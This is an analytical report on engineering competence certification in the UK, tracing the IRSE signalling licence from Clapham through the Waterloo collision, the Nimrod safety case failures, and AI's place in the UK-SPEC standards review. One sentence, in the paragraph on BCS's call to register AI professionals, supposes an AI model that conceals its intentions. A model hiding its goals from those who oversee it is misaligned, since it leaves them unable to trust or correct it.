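The Council left its broad general standard, UK-SPEC, unchanged. It restated the standard for one dangerous setting and gave people who meet the restated version their own entry in the register. The charter allows further sections of the register, so the Council could in principle do the same for another field. However, the launch came nearly eight years after the fire, even though the industry had long-established professions and plenty of chartered engineers to act as reviewers.

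The Council also has no statutory powers, so it cannot by itself stop unregistered people from working on these buildings. Parliament can impose such a rule, as it did for building inspectors in England, who since 2024 have had to register with a statutory regulator to practise.

The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry has put the Council's whole model under pressure. In response, the Council commissioned a review of its regulation. The review is meant to reinforce public benefit as the purpose of registration and to strengthen codes of conduct and continuing development. The Council's trustees see a high risk that reviews of the profession will lead to another body taking over its registers.

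### AI and the Standards Review 2026

The Engineering Council is revising UK-SPEC, its standards for degrees and its registration rules. The review began with six workshops in 2025. The Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2025) lists their subjects, and none is AI. The closest are "Safe, Secure, Resilient Systems" and "Systems and Critical Thinking". The trade magazine Building expects systems thinking to become a core theme of the new standards, which it says are due in 2027.

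Drafting began in August 2026. According to the Engineering Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2026) page, updated in October, three working groups are writing the new texts, and the public consultation should follow in early 2027. The Council has not yet approved any revision.

The Engineering Council's working group, whose advice fed into the review, recommended that the standards should not name AI in their competences or in the learning outcomes for degrees. Its members argued that such wording would soon be out of date, that other technologies would deserve a mention too, and that UK-SPEC has to fit applicants whose involvement with AI varies widely. They preferred learning outcomes that refer to technological and societal change, with guidance on where AI is relevant. They thought competences on such change could wait for a later review, since it seemed unrealistic to expect them of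 engineers before universities had taught them. The Council reviews its standards roughly every five years, so if it follows that advice, a competence about technological change might not reach UK-SPEC until the early 2030s.

This is sensible advice for a general standard. A requirement written around the AI systems of 2024 would have become outdated, and most chartered engineers will never build or assess a model. The revised Statement of Ethical Principles, which underpins the institutions' codes of conduct, is similarly general. Health Estate Journal's *Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering update ethical guidance* reports that the statement's new fifth principle asks engineers to anticipate the misuse of technologies and to take proportionate precautions where harm could be serious or irreversible, without singling out AI.

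A general standard still needs reviewers who can apply it. In an internal survey, one member of the working group wrote that the present pool of trained assessors is "not equipped" to assess people who develop AI into engineering products, and knew of at least one real case. The member added that software had long been a grey area because reviewers never look closely at an applicant's code. This is a single anonymous opinion, and the group's recommendations do not take it up. But peer review requires reviewers who know the applicant's field, and the Council's reviewers are volunteers from the existing membership.

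According to the Engineering Council's *Engage newsletter* (2026), the BCS report *Trustworthy Technology* calls for AI professionals to register. If they registered under a standard as broad as UK-SPEC, their clients would know that they had met a professional standard and were bound by a code of conduct. But clients would not know whether a registrant could judge a developer's claim that its model does not conceal its intentions, unless a reviewer who had done that kind of work had asked the registrant about it.

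## Licences for railway signalling work: the IRSE scheme

Each licence from the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE) covers one kind of work, unlike the title of Chartered Engineer. The scheme grew out of a collision in 1988, after which a public inquiry found that a technician had worked unsafely for his whole career, though his superiors thought highly of him.

### The wire at Clapham Junction

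On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction, in south London, then struck a third train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. In his inquiry report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), the barrister Anthony Hidden traced the collision to a single wire in the signalling system.

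Railway engineers divide a line into sections and put a signal at the start of each. A current in the rails keeps a relay (an electrically operated switch) closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels short out the current and the relay opens. This cuts the supply the signal needs to show anything but red.

In 1988 British Rail, the state-owned railway, was replacing signal wiring around Waterloo station, most of which dated from about 1936. On Sunday 27 November a senior technician had to reroute a circuit through an extra relay on its way to a fuse. He connected the new wires correctly but did not fully disconnect the old wire, which ran straight to the fuse. He left it attached at the fuse, and at the other end he took it off its terminal and pushed it aside without cutting it short, tying it back or taping its bare tip.

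The signal caused no problems for two weeks. On 11 December the technician replaced the neighbouring relay and disturbed the old wire, which moved back against its terminal and let current reach the signal by the old route. The next morning the signal showed a yellow light while a train stood on the section it was supposed to protect.

Hidden found that some of the technician's errors were habits and others were lapses. The technician had never routinely cut old wires short or tied them back, and he believed that pushing them aside was safe. Nobody had told him otherwise in sixteen years. His formal training consisted of a seven-week preliminary course, a four-week signalling course and a few short ones, and he had reached his grade in 1981 through a change in staffing arrangements, without taking an examination. Hidden found the same habits among other technicians and even supervisors in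 the region. But leaving the wire connected to the fuse and its tip untaped was out of character. Hidden concluded that someone had interrupted him partway through the job, and that working seven days a week had probably made him less attentive.

A good assessment could have corrected the technician's habits. That alone might have been enough, because a shortened wire could not have reached its terminal even with the other end still on the fuse. But an assessment could not have prevented the lapses, since someone who works well in front of an examiner can still lose track when a colleague interrupts on another day. The railway needed somebody else to check the work for those.

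A written British Rail instruction required such a check. Before a line reopened, someone other than the installer had to count the wires on each terminal and compare the number with the wiring diagram. The diagram showed one wire at the fuse where there were now two, but nobody did the count. The technician did not know that it was essential. His supervisor spent the day outside with a track gang, never entered the relay room and had never received the instruction that required the count. The testing engineer was responsible for making sure the count took place, and he did not do one either.

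The inquiry report made 93 recommendations, according to the government's statement to MPs in Hansard (1989). Rail Engineer says one of them was for an independent certification scheme for signalling and telecoms staff. The IRSE's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls the accident the "catalyst" for the scheme, which a subcommittee under the signal engineer Colin Porter developed from 1991 and launched in 1994. Erdos (1995), in *A National Approach to Australian Rail Safety Regulation*, traced the scheme to several signalling accidents, including Clapham, and described Australia's progress in adopting it.

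### From checklist to card

A technician who wants a licence today starts by choosing the category that fits the work they do or are training to do. Each category has a Competence Assessment Checklist of the skills and underlying knowledge the work requires. In its instructions, the IRSE advises applicants to read the checklist first, to see which criteria they can already meet and where they need more training or experience.

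Candidates draw their evidence from a logbook of work experience, training, mentoring and qualifications. Holders are responsible for its accuracy, and the IRSE warns in its *Licensing Scheme Logbook and Professional Development Record* that it may revoke the licence of anyone who falsifies an entry. Candidates use the logbook to write a personal statement on each page of the checklist. Each statement must give examples of jobs they have done, with dates and places, and the IRSE does not accept descriptions of what they would do in theory. Candidates can support their statements with photographs, work plans or designs.

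An assessor then watches the candidate do licensable work, either at their normal workplace or in a simulation or training school. The assessor asks what the candidate is doing and what they would do in other circumstances, for example which other kinds of connection they might use on the same cable, and writes an assessment against every criterion. Later, a different assessor interviews the candidate, going through the logbook and the workplace report and asking about their responsibilities on particular jobs and the knowledge behind the work. This assessor also writes an assessment against the criteria. According to the IRSE's *Licensing* page, the two stages are meant to ensure that assessors collect and review the evidence impartially.

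Observation would have had a good chance of exposing the Clapham technician's habits, because he thought his method was safe and had no reason to hide it. It is less likely to catch people who know the right method but skip it when they are alone, since few of them would skip it in front of an assessor. It also depends on the assessor knowing the right method. Supervisors at Clapham shared the technician's habits, so an assessor from the same depot might have seen nothing wrong with a wire pushed to one side. A written checklist helps because people outside the depot can contribute to it, but it has to be specific enough to make the assessor look at what happens to old wires.

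The file then goes to the IRSE, where an authoriser reviews it and decides whether to award the licence. This can take up to 15 working days. A successful candidate receives a card, and the licence is valid for ten years from the date on the card.

Halfway through the licence's term, a competence assessor has to check that the holder has kept their skills and knowledge up to date. Without this surveillance assessment the licence lapses, and the holder may be unable to do licensable work until they are reassessed. Every holder is checked, whereas the Engineering Council checks only a sample of those on its register. Five years between assessments is still long enough for a bad habit to form. That interval is easier to defend in a trade whose equipment can stay in use for half a century, as the Waterloo wiring did, than in a field such as AI.

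Between assessments the IRSE relies on complaints, usually from an employer, a client or the manager of a railway. The complaint may be that a licence holder is not competent, has knowingly done something wrong or has broken the Obligations of Licence Holders, the scheme's rules of professional conduct. As Rail Engineer describes the process, the IRSE notes the complaint on the holder's record, tells the holder to enter it in their logbook and investigates. A sub-committee then reviews the technical evidence. If it upholds the complaint, the holder may have to take further training or may receive an endorsement, which is a public record of the complaint. In the most serious cases the IRSE revokes the licence. Unlike the Engineering Council's appeal panel, the sub-committee considers the quality of the work.

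### Who checks the examiners

The IRSE leaves assessments to approved agencies, and it had 23 of them at the end of 2024. Many are the candidates' own employers. The IRSE's *Assessing Agencies* page names Network Rail, London Underground, Siemens and Hitachi, and says that independent agencies will assess people whose employers are not approved. To be approved, an organisation submits its procedures, a business plan with the number of licences it expects to process, proof of insurance and evidence that its staff are suitably qualified.

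An employer's assessor knows the equipment and can easily watch a candidate on an ordinary job. But the employer also has a reason to be lenient, because a firm short of licensed staff may be unable to do its work. The IRSE also advertises agency status as a way to "generate a new revenue stream". Someone therefore has to check the agencies, though these incentives don't prove that agencies pass people who should fail.

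The IRSE checks the agencies' work partly through its authoriser and partly through audits. The authoriser works from the agency's file, so an agency that wrote convincing reports about weak candidates could probably get them licensed until an auditor looked into how it worked. The IRSE spent £57,521 on audit engineers in 2024, or about £2,500 per agency if all of it went on agency audits. It also holds an annual meeting to tell agencies about problems found in audits, and issues briefing notes on how to interpret the checklists.

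UKAS in turn audits the IRSE every year against ISO/IEC 17024, and the April 2024 audit was satisfactory. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists every licence category the accreditation covers, with the version number of its competence standard. A client can see, for example, that the IRSE now assesses functional testers against version 8. The accreditation cost the IRSE £8,473 in 2024, much less than the cost of the audit engineers who visit the agencies.

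The scheme had 5,856 active licence holders at the end of 2024, up from 5,678 a year earlier, and the IRSE issued 1,747 licences during the year. Licence fees brought in £265,062, or about £150 per licence issued, but this is only a rough guide because the IRSE carries some fee income forward to later years. Candidates or their employers may also have to pay the agency, which tells them the price before it starts. Rail Engineer concedes that the scheme may look complex, costly and "resource hungry" to some people. In 2024 the IRSE's president, Jane Power, began a review of the scheme, with a survey for licence holders and others.

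The IRSE's annual report gives pass rates for its written examinations, which ranged from 50% to 68% in 2024. For licences, it gives only the number issued, not the number refused or revoked, so outsiders cannot tell how often the licence assessments keep out unsuitable people.

### Why signalling staff need a licence

British law on safety-critical railway work leaves employers some choice about how to assess competence. According to ORR guidance, whoever controls the work must keep an up-to-date record of each worker's assessment, make it available for inspection and monitor the worker's competence and fitness. Anyone competent to judge another person impartially and objectively can be an assessor. The same rules require employers to prevent dangerous fatigue, which probably contributed to the lapses at Clapham and which a licence cannot prevent.

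For work on Network Rail infrastructure, Network Rail's *Competence Standard Module* (2023) covers everyone who must hold an IRSE licence under its signalling standard NR/L2/SIG/10160, and sets out how to record those licences. An employer can use a different system only if it can demonstrate "fundamental equivalence" in how it assures competence.

Network Rail owns the track, and anyone who wants to work on its signals has to meet its licence requirement. In practice, this makes a professional body's certificate close to a legal licence. A signalling tester who loses a licence may be unable to do the same job on the main line. Where a railway's owner does not ask for licences, an employer could presumably meet its legal duties with its own assessment.

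### Fifty-one kinds of work

The UKAS schedule of April 2025 contains 51 categories: 26 in signalling, 13 in telecoms, nine for engineering managers, two for technical investigators and one for electrical traction distribution. Signal maintenance alone has seven, including separate licences for maintaining equipment, finding faults and doing both. The list follows established kinds of work. Many speakers at a 2024 IRSE seminar on AI in railways discussed how to assure the safety of machine learning, but no category on the 2025 list mentions it.

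Such fine divisions make it easier to separate the people who design, install and test a circuit. The table below uses the Clapham job to show what each of them contributes. It follows usual signalling practice, not the wording of the checklists, and its last column is a judgement about 27 November, when the old wire's loose end was not touching its terminal.

| Licence | What the holder would check | Would this have found the old wire? |
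|---|---|---|
| Signalling Design Verifier | Whether the wiring diagram gives the signal the right controls | No, because the diagram already showed that the old wire had to go |
| Signalling Verification Tester | Whether the wiring in the relay room matches the diagram, wire for wire | Yes, by finding two wires on the fuse |
| Signalling Functional Tester | Whether each circuit works as the diagram intends, so that opening the new relay cuts the supply | Probably not, because the circuit was working |
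| Signalling Principles Tester | Whether the signal obeys the rules of safe signalling, and turns red for a train anywhere on the track it protects | Probably not, for the same reason |

The difference between functional and principles testing matters most when the design is wrong. If a designer left one section of track out of a signal's controls and the verifier missed the error, the functional tester would find that the circuit worked as drawn. A principles tester, who starts from what the signal should do, could notice that a train on the omitted section did not turn the signal red.

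At Clapham the design was sound and the signal behaved correctly until the old wire moved, so both testers would probably have seen nothing wrong. Counting wires is tedious, but it was the only one of these checks that could find the fault before it had any effect.

All of these checks depend on accurate drawings, and at Clapham the official drawing for part of the job was out of date. The relay room had no space for the new relays, so the technician worked out another route for the wiring, and design staff agreed to it informally. Nobody issued a revised diagram, and he kept the details of the extra connections in his notebook. Someone checking that part of the work against the official drawing would have found wires that it did not show.

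The job on 11 December, when the old wire moved, received even less scrutiny. The technician was replacing a relay with one of the same kind, so the rules did not require a testing engineer, and he was supervising himself. The current list has a separate category for a Signalling Maintenance Tester.

The IRSE treats designing and verifying as separate abilities, as Rae wanted, but its *Licence categories with prerequisites* page requires design verifiers to hold a current designer's licence for the kind of design they verify. A Tester in Charge may rely on a past tester's licence, as long as the IRSE did not revoke it. The stricter rule for verifiers is sensible if verifying means working through the designer's reasoning again, since a verifier whose design knowledge is out of date could repeat the designer's mistake.

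A verifier is therefore also licensed to design, and could do both on the same project. The licence shows that someone can do each job, but somebody still has to ensure that a different person checks the work. British Rail had that rule in 1988, but it failed because the people who should have applied it did not know about it or were busy elsewhere. More licences would not necessarily have changed that.

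People in the industry have also questioned whether the scheme tests the right things. Rail Engineer's *25 years after Clapham a review of signalling procedures* records the view that licensing is fine for technical knowledge but does nothing for "attitude and approach". After a collision at London Waterloo, RAIB's *Report 19/2018* asked Network Rail to improve attitudes as well as depth of knowledge. The Obligations of Licence Holders do cover conduct, but an assessor who spends a few hours with a candidate can much more easily see whether they connect a wire properly than whether they would stop a job that was running late.

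### No licence for the safety assessor

None of the 51 categories is for independent safety assessment. Design verifiers come closest, but they check a design and do not judge the safety argument for a whole system. The IRSE describes the scheme as covering work from maintenance through design, installation and testing to senior technical management, and does not mention safety assessors. The IRSE sometimes withdraws categories, and Network Rail accepts licences in them until they expire, so the current list does not rule out an earlier category for assessors, but nothing in the IRSE's descriptions of the scheme suggests there was one.

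Parts of the licensing method would suit assessors. The scheme already licenses several jobs that presumably consist largely of judgement, such as Senior Engineering Manager (Strategic). An examiner could watch an assessor question a supplier, much as examiners watch technicians in relay rooms. A second examiner could go through the assessor's past observations and ask why they closed each one.

Correct answers would be harder to define for safety assessors than for technicians. Signal engineers agree on what to do with a disconnected wire, so an examiner can see at once when a technician has done it wrong. For a decision such as closing the observation on the Cambrian system, an examiner could judge only whether the assessor's reasons were good, and would need to know the system well to do so. There are probably also far fewer safety assessors than technicians, so each would pay a larger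 share of the cost of writing standards, training examiners and auditing agencies.

For now, the written criteria for safety assessors are in the IET framework, outside the IRSE scheme. A technician who alters signal wiring on Network Rail's track normally needs a personal licence. The assessor who judges the safety case for the whole signalling system does not need an IRSE licence, although their firm may need accreditation.

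## What accidents and studies show about certified competence

The IRSE scheme grew out of one accident, so later accidents on the same railway may reveal its weaknesses. The best documented happened at London Waterloo on 15 August 2017. At about 05:42 a passenger train left platform 11 on a green signal, ran onto a set of points that lay halfway between their two positions, and hit a parked engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody needed treatment for physical injuries. Four wires caused the accident. The evidence indicates that an experienced, certified tester designed this wiring and probably fitted it himself.

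### The extra wires at Waterloo

Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. The set at Waterloo had three pairs of ends, A, B and C, which were meant to move together. Detectors on each pair fed relays in a room near the station, and a signal over the points could turn green only when those relays showed every pair locked in the right position. Until June 2017, according to RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a single circuit ran through all three pairs. That month, contractors enlarging the station split it into one circuit for A and B and another for C.

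The split was safe in itself, but it made the project's test equipment out of date. OSL Rail, which tested the new signalling, had built a desk of switches to simulate trackside equipment while the real equipment was disconnected. After June the desk could simulate only the A and B ends, and nobody had updated its design.

On 13 August a tester at the Wimbledon signalling centre noticed that the C ends were not responding to the desk. He telephoned a functional tester in the Waterloo relay room, whose job was to check that circuits worked as drawn, and asked him to solve the problem. The functional tester studied the drawings and the existing wiring, then linked the two circuits with four wires because he believed that the old combined circuit had simply moved to different terminals. He was copying a colleague's fix on another set of points. He did not realise that those points were in the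 closed part of the station, or that a log entry reminded the tester in charge to remove those wires before trains returned. His own wires made the desk work, but he did not log them, and they were still there when trains started running again.

With the circuits linked, a detector on one pair of ends could energise the relays for all three. This did no harm for a day, because the points stayed where they were. Then, during more testing at about 01:40 on 15 August, the A and B ends moved across and began to return, while the C ends stayed clamped in place under the engineering train. Current from the C detector made the system register the A and B ends as already back in position, so the motor lost power and they stopped partway. The driver of the departing train saw the gap in the rails, although drivers are not expected to look for one, and braked about three seconds before the collision.

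As a physical safeguard, the project's test plan said that staff should clamp and padlock all three pairs of ends and disconnect the motors. But the risk register made the "project team" responsible for this, and the tester in charge assumed that the people managing the track closure would do it. Only the C ends were clamped, because a project manager had separately asked for that in an email about the engineering train.

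### What the tester's certificates had shown

The functional tester had worked on the railway since 2002 and first obtained his testing licences in 2003 and 2004. IRSE testing licences are broad, so Network Rail also requires a certificate of competency for specific activities. An employer's competency manager issues the certificate after reviewing the person's experience and interviewing them, and it generally lasts two years. The tester had passed both assessments, one of them five months before the accident.

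He had also lost a certificate once before. In 2012 he signed paperwork stating that the testing of some points was complete, because someone had assured him it would be. He regained the certificate in 2014 after OSL, his new employer, mentored him. OSL's development plan said he needed to work on his "soft skills", but every step in it was technical, and so were his mentors' comments. OSL's managers told investigators they had thought him cautious since then. RAIB's account of the earlier incident does not mention any complaint to the IRSE.

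At Waterloo he redesigned a circuit without a design licence or the authority to do so, and then tested his own design. He probably also installed it, without the certificate he needed for that work. He said that an installer had fitted the wires on his instructions. Both installers denied it, and the site register showed that one of them was away when the relays began working together at 12:46.

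RAIB concluded that he poorly understood how testing relates to design and installation. The testing standard gave him three safe ways to solve the problem, including numbered test wires, which testers register and count back in before trains run. He chose not to use them because he wanted a solution that would outlast his shift and did not fully understand why only registered wires were allowed. RAIB found no evidence that undue pressure or tiredness explained his actions. His knowledge and conduct both failed, and the two are hard to separate because a rule is easier to ignore for someone who doesn't know its purpose. His licence set out the limits of his authority clearly enough, but nobody else in the room was checking whether he kept to them.

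Three other people with good credentials also made mistakes.

| Role | Evidence of competence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tester in charge | Had done the job since 1993; his licence had expired, but the rules let him continue while he renewed it | Did not tell anyone to secure the points, or to check that they were secure |
| Contractor's responsible engineer, who approved the designs | Authority to work from the design firm Mott MacDonald; held a design-related licence that the post did not require | Approved the desk's drawings without making sure that the main drawings showed its wires |
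| Project engineer, who accepted the designs for Network Rail | Authority to work from Network Rail; also held a design-related licence | Saw that the two designs might drift apart, but accepted an assurance that no further process was needed |

The desk had 664 wires permanently attached to the signalling, and the main drawings showed none of them. Testers in earlier stages should have noticed and reported the extra wires on the terminals, but no one did. On the last night of the works, staff were due to do the wire count that the Clapham inquiry had demanded. They would have had to explain mismatches at hundreds of terminals, which would have made them more likely to overlook a dangerous one.

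RAIB's underlying finding was that the competence systems of OSL, Mott MacDonald and Network Rail "had not addressed the full requirements of the roles". The two engineers' records contained little or nothing about non-technical skills, the industry's term for the social, cognitive and personal abilities that affect how people do technical work, such as recognising when to ask for help. This finding has a weakness, because investigators who know the outcome can relabel almost any bad decision as a lack of non-technical skill. The finding is much stronger for the functional tester, whose employer had recorded the gap years before the accident but had not dealt with it.

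### What the railway changed afterwards

RAIB asked Network Rail to improve signalling staff's attitudes, deepen their knowledge, and better assess and monitor their non-technical skills. It made similar recommendations to OSL and Mott MacDonald. *Collision at London Waterloo* (Stewart, 2019), a letter from ORR to RAIB, sets out Network Rail's plan, which included a review of the requirements for IRSE licence applications. The review was to cover how staff under mentorship were managed and whether the complaints process worked.

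A later letter, *Collision at London Waterloo* (Stewart, 2022), reported a finding that nobody was sure who was responsible for raising a complaint. That is a serious gap in a scheme that relies on complaints to catch problems in the years between assessments. Network Rail made its signalling asset managers accountable for considering whether to complain, and in December 2020 it published clearer guidance. As evidence of success, it cited a design error at Wilton Junction in late 2021, after which the person responsible self-reported. One self-report is encouraging, but a scheme also needs to catch people like the Waterloo tester, who had recorded nothing about his wires.

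Network Rail also wrote a competence module for non-technical skills and began trialling it in May 2021. It reported fewer incidents caused by poor behaviour, but the letter contains no figures and Network Rail was under pressure to show improvement. ORR marked all three recommendations as implemented in March 2022, but OSL told ORR that implementation across the industry had been "anything but consistent", with Network Rail assessing seven skills and other firms five.

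Assessing such skills is still an open problem. Mott MacDonald planned to combine a psychometric profile, the employee's own assessment and a line manager's observations. Each can miss weaknesses. The Waterloo tester was confident enough in his solution to leave it in place, and his managers, who knew him, thought he was careful.

### Other failures on the same railway

Less than eight months before Waterloo, a driver leaving Cardiff Central noticed that the points ahead were set the wrong way and stopped just before them. About three minutes later, another train passed along the line he would have entered. RAIB's *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* (2017) found that engineers had secured only six of the eight sets of redundant points that they should have secured during the Christmas works. The tester in charge signed a certificate for all eight because a construction manager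 had told him they were safe, although the standard required an independent check. The Waterloo tester had lost his certificate for much the same thing. Resources played a larger part at Cardiff, where investigators found that the agreed limits on working hours were widely disregarded.

RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) describes two more failures, both in routine maintenance. At Dalwhinnie, in the Scottish Highlands, a train derailed in April 2021 because a replacement point machine, the unit that moves the rails, wrongly contained extra electrical connections. Technicians had installed it nine months earlier, but were interrupted and so missed part of the final testing. At Wingfield in Derbyshire, in October 2022, a signal showed its red and yellow lights incorrectly the day after staff disconnected and reconnected it.

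According to the same document, these events happened because people departed from "the processes in which they had been assessed as competent". That is a fair description of Waterloo and Cardiff, but it was premature for Wingfield, which RAIB was still investigating. It also fits poorly with the Cambrian failure, which the document covers too, because the main fault there was that nobody had written down a safety requirement.

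### The Cambrian assessor and the limits of a remit

Lloyd's Register Rail, the assessor on the Cambrian line, relied on SNCF's review when it closed its question about GEST, and the paperwork gave it little reason to doubt that review. The supplier's safety report, as quoted in RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), said that the French product already met its safety requirements and did not mention that its design was unfinished. RAIB thought that if the assessor or Network Rail's panel had known this, they might also have reviewed later changes, one of which removed the weakness.

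A second independent body checked that the equipment met European rules for trains to run across borders. Those rules did not cover GEST, so the body did not have to examine in any detail how GEST worked. Neither of the project's two outside assessors had a clear duty to critically examine the requirements that contained the flaw.

According to RAIB's summary, the assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, was required to review the design documentation, but according to the full report, its remit did not include critically assessing the GEST requirements. These statements are consistent only if "review" meant something less than critical assessment, and a remit should make that clear before the work starts.

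If the assessor had compared the documents line by line, it could have found a clue. The system specification contained three requirements about keeping the signallers' screen up to date, and one of them had no counterpart in the software specification. But none of the three said that the screen needed its own data path. To find the flaw, the assessor would have had to ask what the signallers' check assumed, and then whether the software made that assumption true. After the incident, the supplier had to reverse-engineer the software for the investigators because little information survived from the original design.

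The first failure was one of scope, because the assessor's remit left out the weak documents. The second was one of judgement, because the assessor accepted another organisation's review without establishing what it had covered. RAIB's lesson from the second failure is that assessors should understand "the scope and thoroughness of any review undertaken by others" before relying on it, and take extra care when a safety argument rests on earlier use elsewhere. RAIB did not report on the qualifications of the individuals involved or find that they lacked time, so the case doesn't show whether a stricter certificate would have changed anything.

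The assessor's successor company says it has since revised its methods, partly to gain UKAS accreditation. It now checks more systematically that the assumptions behind a system's safety are written down and that every safety requirement is supported by evidence. Those changes address the Cambrian flaw quite directly. ORR has also closed RAIB's recommendation that Network Rail write a procedure for its role as client, including how it specifies the work of independent assessors.

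### An adviser who did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation cases, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

The aircraft's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a privatised defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been present for years, but judged it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had given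 its customer the impression that the job was finished.

The Nimrod review criticises QinetiQ for basic failures. The company never clarified its role, sent a badly briefed representative to an important handover meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading BAE's reports or otherwise checking the work. The Cambrian assessor at least identified the right question, but by the review's account QinetiQ, the Nimrod adviser, never asked one.

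Conduct was the main failure. An unclear scope contributed, because an adviser with no defined role has no standard for deciding when the job is done. Lack of knowledge seems the least likely explanation, since QinetiQ had many engineers, and a person can pass an examination in hazard analysis and still not read the report. Money also mattered in the wider case. According to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a copy of a press report, the ministry had sacrificed safety to cut costs.

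A certificate would have done little to prevent this unless somebody also checked the adviser's work. Asking QinetiQ for its comments on BAE Systems' reports would have been a simple check, since an adviser who had not read them would have had none. That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities he wanted in future safety cases, including that they be succinct and easy to understand. That would help advisers as well as engineers, because people are more likely to read a short safety case.

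### One assessed supervisor for a whole firm

The people who made mistakes at Waterloo had all been individually assessed in some way. Many of the people who do electrical inspections in England have not been, because the main schemes assess one supervisor per firm. Since 2020 the law has required a "qualified and competent person" to inspect the wiring in rented homes, and the government suggests using firms that belong to a recognised scheme.

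The magazine investigation described by Rail Engineer found firms that passed unsafe properties and others that sold landlords upgrades they did not need. According to the investigation, the schemes gave incompetent businesses "a veneer of respectability". The schemes are paid for each report that carries their logo, so they earn more from a firm that produces many hasty reports than from one that produces a few careful ones. Overworked supervisors suggest a lack of resources, while inspectors who never entered the building suggest misconduct. Assessing every inspector would help with the lack of resources because less would depend on one person. It would do little about misconduct, because an inspector who fills in a form from the car may already know how to test a circuit.

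In the article, Paul Darlington presents the IRSE licence as the better model because it belongs to the individual. He is also managing editor of the IRSE's magazine, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The Waterloo accident shows that individual licences have limits too.

### What a list of accidents leaves out

Since Network Rail requires licences for testing, almost any accident caused by testing will involve a licence holder, whether or not the scheme works. These cases therefore do not show that licences are ineffective. Licence holders must also do a very large number of jobs that go well, which nobody investigates. Nor does anyone count the accidents avoided because an assessor turned down a weak candidate or a technician learned the right method while preparing for an assessment.

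A comparison of the railway before and after 1994, when licensing began, would not settle the question either. The Clapham inquiry led to licensing, but also to a design handbook, a national testing standard, independent wire counts and limits on overtime. If signalling accidents became rarer, any of these could be the reason. Accidents can, however, show how a person with a valid certificate goes wrong. At Waterloo and Cardiff, and in the Nimrod case, the step people missed was usually one they could easily have taken.

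Economists have looked for better comparisons in places where licensing rules differ. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the dental health of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser rules for licensing dentists. Recruits from the stricter states did not have better teeth, but dental treatment cost more in those states. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues, 2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licensing at different times. Requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 to 8%.

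The two results are compatible, because a first licensing requirement can remove people with hardly any training, while stricter requirements for an occupation that already has long training and examinations may add little except cost. Safety assessment today falls between these cases. Most assessors are trained engineers, but few have had their skill at assessment examined. Safety assessment is also much harder to study, because the failures that assessors are supposed to prevent are rare, whereas researchers can count decayed teeth and deaths in childbirth.

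The same rarity makes it hard for assessors to learn from their mistakes. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether using experts, and combining their opinions, makes estimates of safety risk more accurate or only makes people more confident in them. Experts generally improve when they soon find out whether they were right, but safety assessors seldom find out at all unless someone sets a test case with a known answer. On the Cambrian line, the system had been in full use for more than six years before a driver noticed that his screen was wrong and the flaw came to light. Three drivers had passed through the area before him without reporting anything.

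## Bodies of knowledge: lessons from software and cyber security

A test case with a known answer is useful only if practitioners agree that the answer is right. Signal engineers mostly agree, but people in newer occupations often have to build that agreement. One way to do so is to publish a body of knowledge, an agreed account of what practitioners should know, which courses and examinations can use.

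Software engineers began writing their body of knowledge in 1998, and cyber security specialists began theirs in 2017. Both groups also tried to build a profession, with very different results. American examiners dropped the licensing examination for software engineers after April 2019 because hardly anyone took it. In Britain, everyone on a team that tests government computer systems under an official scheme has had to hold a professional title since the end of March 2026.

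### Writing down what practitioners know

The IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), two American societies for computing professionals, jointly started the software project. Bourque, Dupuis and colleagues (1999) explained in *The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* that the project was needed because, without broad agreement on what the discipline contains, nobody can validate a licensing examination, design a course that prepares people for it or set criteria for accrediting the course.

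The knowledge was already in books and papers, so the editors wrote a guide to it. The 1999 draft had ten areas, such as testing and design. One or more named specialists described each area in about ten pages, listing its topics and the best sources on each. The editors also planned to rate how deeply students needed to learn each topic, so that a course designer could see whether they only had to know about a technique or had to be able to judge it.

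The editors' hardest decision was what to leave out. They wanted "generally accepted" knowledge, which applies to most projects most of the time and has wide support. As a more precise test, they asked what a graduate with four years' experience should study for a licensing examination. They left out immature research and specialised knowledge that only some projects need, but included ideas they expected to become accepted within three to five years.

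Drafts then go through three rounds of review, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* page. Invited experts comment as they would on an academic paper, a larger group of practitioners answers about 14 set questions on relevance and usefulness, and finally the public can comment on specific lines. The first edition came out in 2004. The current one, published in 2024 and slightly revised in September 2025, has 18 areas, and volunteers are already working on the next. Software security became its own area only in 2024, which shows how slowly a consensus document can change.

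The British government paid for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), and its academic editors began by asking people what it should cover. In 11 workshops, 106 people from industry and universities sorted topics into those to include, set aside or discard. They came up with 906 different terms, of which 660 occurred only once. The editors also interviewed ten experts, ran a survey and compared 44 documents, including textbook contents pages and the syllabuses of existing certificates. They reduced all this to 19 areas. When they published the list for comment in September 2017, the replies gave them no reason to add or remove any. The people consulted seem to have broadly agreed on what the subject covers, although they used very different terms for it.

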